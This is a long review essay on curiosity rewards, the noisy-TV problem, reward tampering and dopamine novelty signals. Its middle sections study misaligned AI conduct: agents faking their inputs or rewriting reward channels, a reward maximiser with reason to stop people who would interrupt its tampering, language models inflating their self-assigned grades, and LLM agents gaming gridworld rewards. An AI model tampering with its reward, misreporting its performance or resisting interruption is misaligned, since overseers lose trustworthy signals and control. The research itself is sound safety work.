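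The researchers also used MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random observations instead. The table shows the percentage of possible combinations of position and speed that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Method | No noise | Noise on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
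| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise reduced exploration least for Learning Progress Monitoring, but the method was not the best explorer without noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain, because its results varied widely between runs. In a three-dimensional maze, it visited the most places with a wall of static and with noise on demand, and came close to the best method when there was no noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, it began scoring within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million to reach similar scores.

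Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the total improvement across everything the agent has seen. Suppose the model's error on one picture falls from 7 to 5, then to 2 and finally to 1. The improvements are 2, 3 and 1, which add up to 6, the difference between the first error and the last. The agent therefore doesn't have to recheck its whole history at every step. It can be paid for the current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training:

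r = e(now) − e(end of training)

Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic trains on the error measured just after each update. The one-step reward uses the same noisy measurement, but the critic averages it over many visits and over similar places. Unlike Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards progress the model has already made, this method rewards progress it could still make. It can also avoid rewarding events that are predictable in principle but too hard for the agent's model, such as the gunshots that attracted agents in DMLab, because the estimated final error includes whatever the model can't learn.

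Bhaskara and Wang tested agents in a 30 by 30 grid where every cell showed a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell had its own fixed picture, while cells in the other half showed new random pixels on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent's model predicted the fixed pictures. A perfect model would score 0. The last column shows the share of time each agent spent in the half with fixed pictures late in training, usually over the last 5,000 steps.

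| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation on the pictures | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic, separate estimate for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
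| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Schmidhuber's one-step reward did not fail completely, as prediction error did, but it did worse than moving at random. Random movement is a strong baseline here, as Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge, because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. The results for distillation depended heavily on the choice of input, since the agent got stuck in the noise when it was rewarded for new pictures but not when it was rewarded for new positions.

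The time agents spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain their errors. The visit-count agent spent more time there than most of the others and still learned badly, while the agent whose critic kept a separate estimate for each cell spent only 32% of its time there and came close to the best result. Which cells an agent visits, and in what order, probably also matters, because the model trains on one observation at a time and can forget earlier ones.

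The critic can also overestimate the noise in a learnable cell. The reward then drops to zero, and the agent has little reason to return and correct the estimate. An underestimate is easier to fix because the agent keeps coming back, and the extra visits correct it. The grid is so far the only test of the method, and it included neither Learning Progress Monitoring nor noise subtraction. Researchers are still looking for better measures of progress. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), for example, proposes one based on how training changes the model's parameters.

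### Can a curious agent miss the most informative action?

Even a perfectly measured reward may not lead an agent to the most informative experience. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) demonstrates this with an imaginary machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting it and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. Playing keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours that respond to the machine's buttons. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, and it will notice the alarm either way.

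Inspecting is more informative than playing. An agent that inspected can generate realistic display output because it knows the rule. Playing doesn't reveal what inspection would have shown, because silence of any length fits both an alarm that never rings and one that rings later.

Several common rewards still favour playing. A pseudo-count bonus favours it over any run of 64 steps or more, because the display keeps producing varied observations. A reward for surprise favours it with any discount factor. A reward for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions influence what it will observe, also favours it, because the display responds to the buttons and the alarm doesn't.

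Rewarding information gain does better, because with any discount factor below 1, the best policy is to inspect. Without discounting, all policies tie, because even an agent that plays eventually gains the same 2 bits by waiting for the alarm. Information gain fails in this environment only in the undiscounted case, though *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), a paper on a different kind of intrinsic reward, lists it among the objectives that fail there. Viteri and colleagues also proved that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, total information gain always ranks a policy that explores strictly better above one that explores worse.

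Another of their examples applies more directly to learning progress. An agent has two buttons. One reveals a hidden fact about the world, a 0 or a 1, and the other produces a random 0 or 1. Whichever button the agent presses first, the machine repeats the result forever. Both buttons produce a record of a single repeated digit, so a reward based only on how well the agent can compress its record doesn't depend on which button revealed the fact. Under one of the two possible wirings, pressing the useless button is therefore among the best policies. The result may not hold if the program that scores the record also has information about how the buttons are wired.

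These results refute the idea that maximising any reasonable curiosity reward will produce the best exploration. They don't show that learning-progress methods fail in practice, because the proofs concern ideal policies and involve no training. The standard of exploration is also demanding because it is based on the worst possible world. In the alarm example, the agent initially gives the alarm a 50% chance of ringing and assigns lower probabilities to longer delays. After ten silent checks, it would put the chance of a later alarm at about 0.1%, so on average it would lose little by having skipped the inspection.

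### Do language-model agents learn as they explore?

Developers now describe some language-model agents as curious. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, argue that most of these agents lack what the word used to mean. An agent can produce more varied answers by sampling more randomly or trying several lines of reasoning, but its underlying model stays the same. The researchers say that a curious agent should:

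- predict how its environment will respond to its actions
- improve those predictions during the task, using what it observes
- choose actions partly because it expects to learn from them
- keep what it has learned after the original observations have left its context, the text it can currently take into account

For open-ended research, they add that the agent should choose for itself what to investigate.

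One training method adds a "curiosity" bonus when the model assigns its own answer a low probability. Unusual answers can help a model escape a poor strategy, but the bonus can rise without the model learning anything about its environment. This bonus is further from measuring learning progress than the reward in the noisy TV problem, which at least depends on predictions about the outside world.

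One objection is that language models already learn from their context, since their predictions improve as observations accumulate even though their weights don't change. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two requirements, but reply that the agent still doesn't choose actions in order to learn and that the improvement disappears with the context. The last requirement, that learning persists, is partly a matter of definition, since an agent could be curious for an hour and then forget everything. The third, that the agent chooses actions in order to learn, is easier to test. Given two actions that are equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and the preference should disappear when the intrinsic reward is removed.

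Elmoznino and colleagues tried to build an agent of this kind by training a policy to maximise the learning progress of a sequence model that learns from its context. They proved that no reward based on a finite number of such a model's predictions can match the true information gain on average in every environment. Such a reward can come close when the outcome of an action doesn't depend on the current situation, as when a scientist chooses which independent measurement to take next. In experiments of this type, their agents learned to collect data well.

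Learning progress was also too hard to estimate in WorldLLM, a language-model system that writes hypotheses about its environment and revises them as it acts. As a result, rewarding prediction error worked better than rewarding progress. Amayuelas and colleagues consider WorldLLM one of the few language-model systems to meet their first four requirements.

### Learning that doesn't help with the task

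Suppose the television shows thousands of films instead of static. An agent rewarded for learning progress would ignore the static, but it could spend a long time learning to predict the films. If its task had nothing to do with the television, this would still be capture by stimulation. The reward from each film would fade as the agent learned it, but with enough films, the agent might still be watching new ones when training ended.

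The Curiosity-Critic grid already resembles such a library. Its learnable half consists of 450 arbitrary pictures, and the most successful agents were the ones that learned them best. Learning them was the purpose of the experiment, but the pictures had no other use. Even the agent that knew the true noise level had an average error of 1.74 after 35,000 steps, so these few pictures could have kept providing rewards after the experiment ended.

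In Bank Heist, some of the noise-subtracting agents that Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained became very good explorers. They discovered that the police would not chase them if they didn't rob any banks, so they drove around the mazes undisturbed in extremely long episodes. The goal of the game is to rob banks, but these agents received no extrinsic reward for doing so, and escaping the noise did not provide one.

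Designers usually add a reward for the task, but they still have to decide how much weight to give curiosity. None of these methods determines the right weight, because none measures whether what the agent learns is useful. Amayuelas and colleagues list the balance between curiosity and task reward as an open problem for language-model agents, which can take any action they can put into words.

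## Agents that produce their own input or reward

An agent with a television depends on the world for its pictures. A remote control lets it choose when the picture changes but not what appears. An agent that could choose exactly what it observes would no longer need the television. If its reward were part of what it observes, it could choose the reward too.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied such agents using an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also gives the box a program that converts the observation from the world into the one the agent receives. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The box stands for any means of controlling one's own input, such as rewiring a sensor.

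The idealised agents in this analysis have unlimited computing power, consider every computable environment that fits their experience, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. They don't know in advance that the box exists, but they can explore and assign a probability P to its existence.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, utility is the reward, a number between 0 and 1. Ring and Orseau compare two plans for it:

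- **Use the box to set the reward to 1.** This works if the box exists, so the expected reward per step is at least P, even if the plan earns nothing otherwise.
- **Leave the box alone.** If the box exists, the agent earns the average reward r̄ that the world offers. If it doesn't, the agent earns at most 1. The expected reward is therefore at most Pr̄ + (1 − P).

The agent will prefer the box once P is greater than Pr̄ + (1 − P), which rearranges to

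P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If the average reward from the world is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that there is one. If the average is 0.9, it will do so by the time it is 91% sure. These thresholds favor the honest plan because they assume that, if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing and the honest plan earns a perfect reward. A real agent that could try the box with little loss of reward might do so at a much lower probability.

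A goal-seeking agent has a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If the box can produce convincing observations in one step and reaching the goal takes five, the agent will use the box by the time P exceeds 2⁻⁴, or about 6%.

A prediction-seeking agent gets utility from each correct prediction, so it will program the box to show something perfectly predictable. It then gets stuck, just as an agent attracted to unpredictable input gets stuck watching a noisy TV.

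The reinforcement-learning agent only has to overwrite the reward, so it can still observe the world accurately. The other two agents have to replace their observations, so they no longer see the real world. Ring and Orseau compare the first agent's behaviour with human drug use, but note that the agent can still reason and receive information. They call their results "statements" backed by "arguments" because not all of the results have rigorous proofs.

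### Why knowledge is harder to fake

Ring and Orseau's fourth agent seeks knowledge by trying to rule out as many possible environments as it can. The box is little use for this, because the agent wrote the program and already knows what it will show. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent, alone among the four, will not consistently use the box. Orseau gave the same explanation in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, where he said that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment but cannot fake knowledge.

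Orseau also conceded that the 2011 agent only works in deterministic environments, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. The agent measures how much it has learned by how improbable its history was in advance. Each flip of a fair coin roughly halves the probability of that history, so the agent counts every flip as learning. Although the agent resists the delusion box, Orseau said that it might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could reasonably call this self-delusion.

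Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this with an agent whose hypotheses can include randomness. Its utility is information gain, which Houthooft and colleagues later approximated for neural networks. The 2013 paper showed that the agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

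Ring and Orseau suggested that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it behaves as its designers intended. But this is because its designers wanted only knowledge. Someone who wanted a clean office would get an agent that studied the office until it understood it. If they added a reward for cleaning, the agent could again use the delusion box to set that reward itself.

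### Tampering with the reward function or its input

In a real system, the reward usually comes from a program that reads sensors, so an agent can interfere with either the program or its input. Everitt and colleagues treat these as two kinds of reward tampering.

In reward-function tampering, an agent changes the program that computes its reward or the feedback that trains that program. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Wireheading got its name from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes, and Everitt and colleagues also classify these experiments as reward-function tampering.

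Input tampering gives the program misleading information without changing the program itself. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that the car has arrived, and then stop driving. Metoyer also counts an action that resets an agent's internal needs as input tampering, because it changes the need levels that the reward function reads.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds with a small grid in which an agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In one version, the agent can step on squares that control whether rocks and diamonds earn or lose points. The best policy for a reward maximiser is to make both earn points and then collect everything. In the other, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

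Input tampering is the harder kind to define, because an agent changes its input every time it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues define it by how the input relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. Designers expect this relationship to vary within some range, and an agent tampers if it pushes the relationship outside that range. The definition works well in clear cases, but three examples show how much it depends on what the designer intended.

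In the first case, the cleaning robot shuts its eyes. This is input tampering, because the image no longer depends on the mess and a designer would hardly have intended the robot to work that way. If the robot instead stared at a clean patch of wall, that would probably count as ordinary reward hacking, because turning its head is within the intended range, even though the reward and the mess would be the same.

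The garden with the bucket comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of simple environments for testing whether agents behave safely. The plants are tomatoes, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. If the agent spent a whole 100-step episode in the bucket, a tomato watered at the start would have about a 5% chance of still being watered at the end.

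Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't a clever solution like switching on a sprinkler. The reward would be the same in both cases, because every plant would look watered. The agent could learn the difference by stepping out of the bucket and looking again, since the plants would be dry, but a reward that depends only on the current view gives it no incentive to act on that difference.

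For the third example, imagine an agent that is rewarded when a thermostat in a cold room reads 20 °C, and that holds a lit match under the sensor. The thermostat still correctly measures the air around it, and the program still correctly converts the reading into a reward, but the match has changed how the reading relates to the temperature of the room. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar case, a picture held in front of a camera, and say that the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. If the agent instead put a small heater next to the thermostat, the heater would warm the sensor a lot and the room a little. Whether this counts as tampering depends on how evenly the designer expected the room to be heated.

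### The argument that capable agents will tamper

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win. A sufficiently intelligent one, they argue, will realise that it can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward whatever happens on the board. The argument has four premises:

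- The agent chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most observed reward.
- The reward reaches the agent through a process that its actions can affect.
- The agent understands the world well enough to find a way to tamper and to predict the result.
- Tampering brings more reward than doing the task, after allowing for its costs and risks.

If all four hold, the agent will tamper. Suppose the chess agent has an 80% chance of winning and otherwise loses. Its expected reward from playing is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. If it has a 90% chance of changing the sensor, and loses the game if it fails, its expected reward from tampering is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, so it should tamper.

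Everitt and Hutter contrast this agent with one that scores the state of the board itself. The second agent gains nothing from changing the sensor, because that doesn't change the board. They compare the two agents to people offered Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that would give them the most pleasant delusions but make them useless to the real world. The reward maximiser would enter the machine, but the agent that scores the board would not.

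The second premise is hard to avoid because sensors and computers are part of the world the agent acts in. The third depends on the agent's abilities. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues thought that most reinforcement-learning agents couldn't yet tamper seriously, but expected this to change.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), focused on how an agent might learn to tamper with its reward. In their example, a box displays a number showing how well things are going, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent's experience is equally consistent with its reward being the number on the box or the number the camera sees. A good planner has a reason to find out which is true, perhaps by putting a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent has learned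 that it can raise its reward by changing what the camera sees.

Africa and Ting proved a version of the fourth premise. They assume that tampering always brings the maximum reward of 1, that the agent can tamper in any state, and that working on the task brings a lower average reward of at most r_task. Tampering is then better by at least 1 − r_task, however much the agent discounts the future. An agent that always tampers gets the highest possible return, while one that spends a step on the task loses at least 1 − r_task, which it can't make up later. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, which may not hold in practice. Tampering might fail, take effort, or lead someone to switch the agent off.

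Tampering with the input can also deprive the agent of useful information. If the agent and its reward function share a camera, covering the camera keeps the agent from seeing threats to its future reward. Everitt and colleagues note that this disincentive disappears when the agent and its reward function use separate sensors.

These drawbacks might make an agent more dangerous instead of more honest. If people might interrupt the tampering, a reward maximiser has a reason to stop them. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case where the agent keeps its maximum reward only as long as its code survives, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to survive.

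### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

The main objection to this argument concerns its first premise. In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), Alex Turner argued that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues reward. Reward changes the agent's network, strengthening whatever led to the rewarded actions. A robot trained this way might end up pursuing clean floors, or something that coincided with clean floors during training. It could understand that shutting its eyes would raise its reward and still have no reason to do so.

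The way agents learn supports part of this. A temporal-difference agent learns its value estimates from rewards it has received, so if the robot never shut its eyes during training, no update would have directly favoured doing so. Whether it learns to tamper therefore depends on what it happens to try, as well as on which policy would bring the most reward.

The objection is much weaker against the agents that Ring and Orseau, and Everitt and Hutter, describe, because those agents choose actions by calculating the reward they expect. Everitt and colleagues also limit their analysis to agents that optimise reward. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether real training will produce such agents. An agent that plans with a learned model of its own future rewards is close to this kind by design. For a network trained only to produce rewarded actions, the answer probably depends on its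 training. If the actions that earn reward often differ from those that accomplish the intended task, training will favour the ones that earn reward.

Even if Turner is right, an agent can learn to tamper without pursuing reward. If it tampers once by accident, training makes it more likely to do so again. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on the tomato garden for a million steps. Both learned to alter their observations instead of watering the plants. The networks were small and began with largely random moves, so their behaviour is evidence that reward can reinforce tampering, but not that the agents understood what they were doing.

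### Evidence from language models

Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment tests whether reward reinforces tampering in language models. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles. They used three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model gave an answer and its reward was the answer's measured accuracy.
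- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

The honest condition, in which grades did not affect the reward, provides a baseline because a model might overrate itself anyway. On summaries, the average grade in this condition exceeded the measured accuracy by about 0.55. When the grade was the reward, the gap rose to about 0.92. Control over the reward therefore made the overrating considerably worse, but more than half of the gap was present without it.

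Some of that baseline gap may come from the scoring method rather than overconfidence. The researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference. A good summary in different words can score low, so a model that gives itself a much higher grade isn't necessarily wrong. Tasks with clear answers avoid this problem, and on those the models in the honest condition showed little or no inflation. In the selfgrade condition, inflation on film reviews was about 0.20.

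Mistral-7B inflated its own grades but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right. The reward in this condition did not depend on the answer, so training gave the model no direct incentive to answer well or badly.

The results fit the tampering argument and Turner's objection equally well. The models had to produce a grade every time, so they did not need to discover the reward channel or plan to exploit it. Training only had to make high grades more likely. Africa and Ting acknowledge that this is a structurally simple form of wireheading and that larger models might resist it or exploit it more subtly.

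Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of the safety gridworlds. The models saw the grid and the available actions, but the prompt did not explain the goal, the rewards or what would be safe. In the tomato garden, the researchers recorded both the observed reward and a hidden score based on how many plants were actually watered.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
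|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Three of the four models got more reward than their watering earned, which Çağatan and Zhao consider consistent with exploiting the observation channel. But nobody had told the models to water the tomatoes, so some may have entered the bucket because they didn't know what it was. The researchers estimate the maximum observed reward at about 55, based on the 2017 experiments. Episodes in those experiments could be twice as long, so the real maximum may be closer to half that. GPT-5-mini's 13.26 is below even this lower figure, so it probably did not spend the whole episode in the bucket.

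Another of the gridworlds shows that such scores can mislead. One tile may shut the agent down, and a safe agent should not try to disable it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. When it was shut down, it concluded that it had picked the object up. A similar misunderstanding could also make a model look like it is tampering.

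Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on some of the rewards. In a simple boat race, an agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and stepping back and forth over one tile earns as many points as sailing around the track. Before training, the models performed poorly on both observed reward and progress around the track. After training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had an observed reward of about 22 but still made almost no progress. According to the researchers, the models found the back-and-forth trick immediately, and training reinforced it before they had completed a lap.

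The boat race involves no false input, but the explanation fits Turner's view that reward strengthens what an agent already does. On that view, a model might never learn to tamper if it first found a legitimate way to earn reward. The tomato garden would be a good test of this, but Çağatan and Zhao did not include it in their training runs.

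## Dopamine, novelty and the search for stimulation

Unlike the agents described so far, animals have no designer who chooses their rewards. In the 1990s, however, neuroscientists noticed that the activity of brain cells that release the chemical dopamine is much like the temporal-difference error. These cells also respond to sights and sounds that are merely new. Animals may therefore have something like a built-in curiosity reward, which could share the weaknesses of artificial curiosity rewards.

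### Dopamine as a prediction error

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on to receive a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

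The temporal-difference error follows the same pattern. The timing of the drop is especially informative because nothing happens in the outside world at that moment, so a neuron that only reacted to events would not show it.

Between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons responded in these ways. They fired similarly for a piece of apple and a drop of juice, so the signal seems to reflect how good a reward is but not what it is. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal relying on this signal alone might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

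These recordings are correlational, but later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes one that Steinberg and colleagues published in 2013. It relied on an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that one cue predicts food, it learns little about a second cue that appears alongside the first, because the food is no surprise. When the researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second cue. Other researchers found that inhibiting the neurons mimicked a negative prediction error.

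### The debate over the theory

Dudhabhate and Costa consider the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also think the field is probably moving to a new framework that will either greatly improve the temporal-difference theory or abandon it. Dopamine signals mostly fit the theory in tasks that a simple temporal-difference model can solve. The exceptions come from more complicated tasks and from neurons that project to other parts of the brain.

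Some of these exceptions only require adjustments to the theory. For example, dopamine gradually rises in the nucleus accumbens, a region of the ventral striatum that many dopamine neurons project to, as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The prediction error should be zero during the approach, but a temporal-difference model can produce this ramp if value climbs steeply enough near the goal. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* found that whether ramps appear depends on the time between trials, which is harder for the theory to explain.

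The speed of learning poses a more serious challenge. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played mice a short tone and gave them sugar water a second later. One group had about a minute between trials and another had ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average before licking in anticipation, while the second needed 8.8, so both took about an hour and a half of training. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after fewer trials in the second group, 3.6 instead of 36. A standard temporal-difference agent learns a fixed fraction of the prediction error on each trial, so it should have learned much more from ten times as many trials in the same time.

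Burke and colleagues favour a model of retrospective learning, in which the animal works out which cues came before a reward once it arrives, and dopamine controls how much it learns. The animal learns more from each reward when rewards are further apart. A temporal-difference model could also fit the results if its step size grew with the time between rewards, but the researchers consider this ad hoc.

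In another group, only half the tones led to a reward. The dopamine response to the tone appeared, on average, 82 unrewarded trials before the dip in dopamine when a reward was missing. In a basic temporal-difference model, the dip should appear no later than the response to the tone. However, dips may be harder to detect, because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing can't drop by much.

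There is also evidence for forward-looking predictions. Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards, which weakened the animals' learned link between a cue and a reward. The link weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when another cue preceded them, which the researchers took as evidence against retrospective learning. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as similar, which would have protected the link as long as some cue came before every reward.

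A third view is that dopamine makes a cue attractive instead of updating a prediction. This attraction is called incentive salience. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a review from April 2026, bases its case on differences between individual animals. Some animals approach a cue that signals food, while others go to where the food will arrive. Both types have learned what the cue means, but the dopamine response moves from the food to the cue only in the first type. If dopamine only signaled prediction errors, the response should move in both types.

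Recent recordings also suggest that the answer varies within the brain. In *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, from June 2026, the size of the expected reward affected dopamine release at 17 of 37 sites in monkeys. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, from August 2026, reports that dopamine signals depend more on the intensity of a stimulus in some regions than in others.

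The firing pattern is therefore much better established than the claim that the brain runs a temporal-difference algorithm. The comparison with artificial agents requires only that dopamine strengthens behaviour that leads to unexpectedly good outcomes, and that the brain treats some kinds of stimulation as good.

### Responses to stimuli that predict nothing

Schultz and colleagues noted that dopamine neurons also fire when a new stimulus makes an animal turn towards it, usually only for the first few presentations. *Novelty or Surprise?* describes this as an important problem for the theory that dopamine signals temporal-difference error, because the neurons respond even to sudden lights and sounds that have never come before a reward. With no reward and no learned value, the error should be 0.

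Kakade and Dayan, in *Dopamine* (2002), offered two explanations. The first concerns stimuli that resemble something rewarding. In one experiment, a monkey sat in front of two boxes, one that always contained food and one that never did. When the door of the empty box opened, dopamine neurons fired briefly and then dropped below their normal rate. Kakade and Dayan suggested that the monkey needed a moment to tell which door had opened. If the food is worth 2 and the doors are equally likely to open, the monkey expects a value of 1 when it sees a door start to open. The prediction error is +1 at that moment and −1 when the monkey sees that the door belongs to the empty box.

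The second explanation covers stimuli that are simply new. Kakade and Dayan propose that the brain adds a novelty bonus, n, to the reward:

δ = r + n + V(next) − V(now)

The bonus shrinks as the stimulus becomes familiar. The animal comes to value whatever leads to something new, as an artificial agent does when given a curiosity reward. Kakade and Dayan warn that the bonus can harm behaviour if it doesn't fade quickly enough.

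They also considered a safer alternative called a shaping bonus, which Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999. It adds a number φ to the value of a new state instead of to the reward:

δ = r + φ(next) − φ(now) + V(next) − V(now)

Suppose an animal looks at 50 unfamiliar pictures and then returns to familiar surroundings. Each picture has a φ of 1, and the surroundings have a φ of 0. Going to the first picture adds 1, moving between pictures adds nothing, and going back subtracts 1, so the trip earns 0 in total. With a novelty bonus of 1 per picture, the trip would earn 50. A shaping bonus can therefore attract an animal to new things without rewarding it for staying there. Kakade and Dayan acknowledge that this guarantee may fail if φ shrinks with familiarity.

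A shaping bonus should cause a burst followed by a dip the first time a stimulus appears, while a novelty bonus can cause a dip only after some learning. Recordings from cats that heard new sounds show a burst and a dip, but it isn't clear how the dip developed over the first few trials.

Later work supports a special role for novelty, although researchers disagree about where in the brain it acts. According to the review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, brain scans showed that the human midbrain responded to new images but not to images that were merely rare or unpleasant. A later study found this response only when the new images were unexpected, as a prediction error would require. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* proposes that the fastest part of the dopamine response encodes novelty, while activity from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after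 a cue fits a prediction error.

*Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* found that, in mice, new cues strongly excited dopamine signals in the posterior striatum, while signals in the ventral striatum responded only after a cue had come with a reward. But *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli* (2025) found that new stimuli did increase dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum, and changed how dopamine there responded to other, familiar stimuli.

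### How much people will pay for novelty

*Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (Wittmann, Daw and colleagues, 2008) tested whether a novelty bonus affects people's choices. Fifteen adults in a brain scanner repeatedly chose among four landscape photographs. Each photograph had a fixed but unknown chance of paying £1, and occasionally a different photograph replaced one of the four. Participants had seen half of the photographs several times beforehand but had learned nothing about their payoffs. An unfamiliar photograph was therefore no more likely to pay than a familiar one, and its payoff was no more uncertain.

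People still preferred the unfamiliar photographs. The researchers fitted a temporal-difference model to the choices and found that participants acted as if an unfamiliar photograph was initially worth 41 pence and a familiar one 37 pence. Participants took home only 20% of their winnings, so the 4-pence difference was worth less than a penny to them. Across individuals, this novelty bonus ranged from −17% to 53% of the value of a familiar photograph, so some people avoided novelty.

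Activity in the ventral striatum tracked both the ordinary prediction error and the extra error due to the bonus. The bonus signal was stronger in people whose choices showed a larger bonus and in those who scored higher on a novelty-seeking questionnaire.

This evidence is correlational. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine, and Wittmann and colleagues accept that another brain area could produce the preference while the striatum merely reflects the resulting choice. Fifteen people is also a small sample for studying differences between individuals.

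The bonus in their model is a higher starting value, so it disappears as the person tries the photograph and learns how much reward it brings. Kakade and Dayan point out that a fixed shaping bonus is equivalent to such a starting value. The experiment therefore shows that novelty can influence a choice, but not that it can keep someone from their goal for long.

### Animals that work for lights and sounds

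Animals will also work for stimulation when it leads to nothing else, an effect called sensory reinforcement. They learn to press a key just to put their head into a new compartment or to see new images. Olsen and Winder developed a version for mice called operant sensation seeking, where "operant" means that the animal must act to get the stimulus.

*Operant Sensation Seeking Requires Metabotropic Glutamate Receptor 5 (mGluR5)* describes a set-up in which a mouse presses an active lever to make lights flash for 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds. The duration and speed are random, as is whether each flash appears on the left or right. The mouse also hears the pump that would deliver a drug in other experiments, but here the pump delivers nothing. A second lever does nothing, which helps researchers distinguish interest in the stimulus from general restlessness. The mouse is in much the same position as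 an artificial agent with a remote control for a noisy TV.

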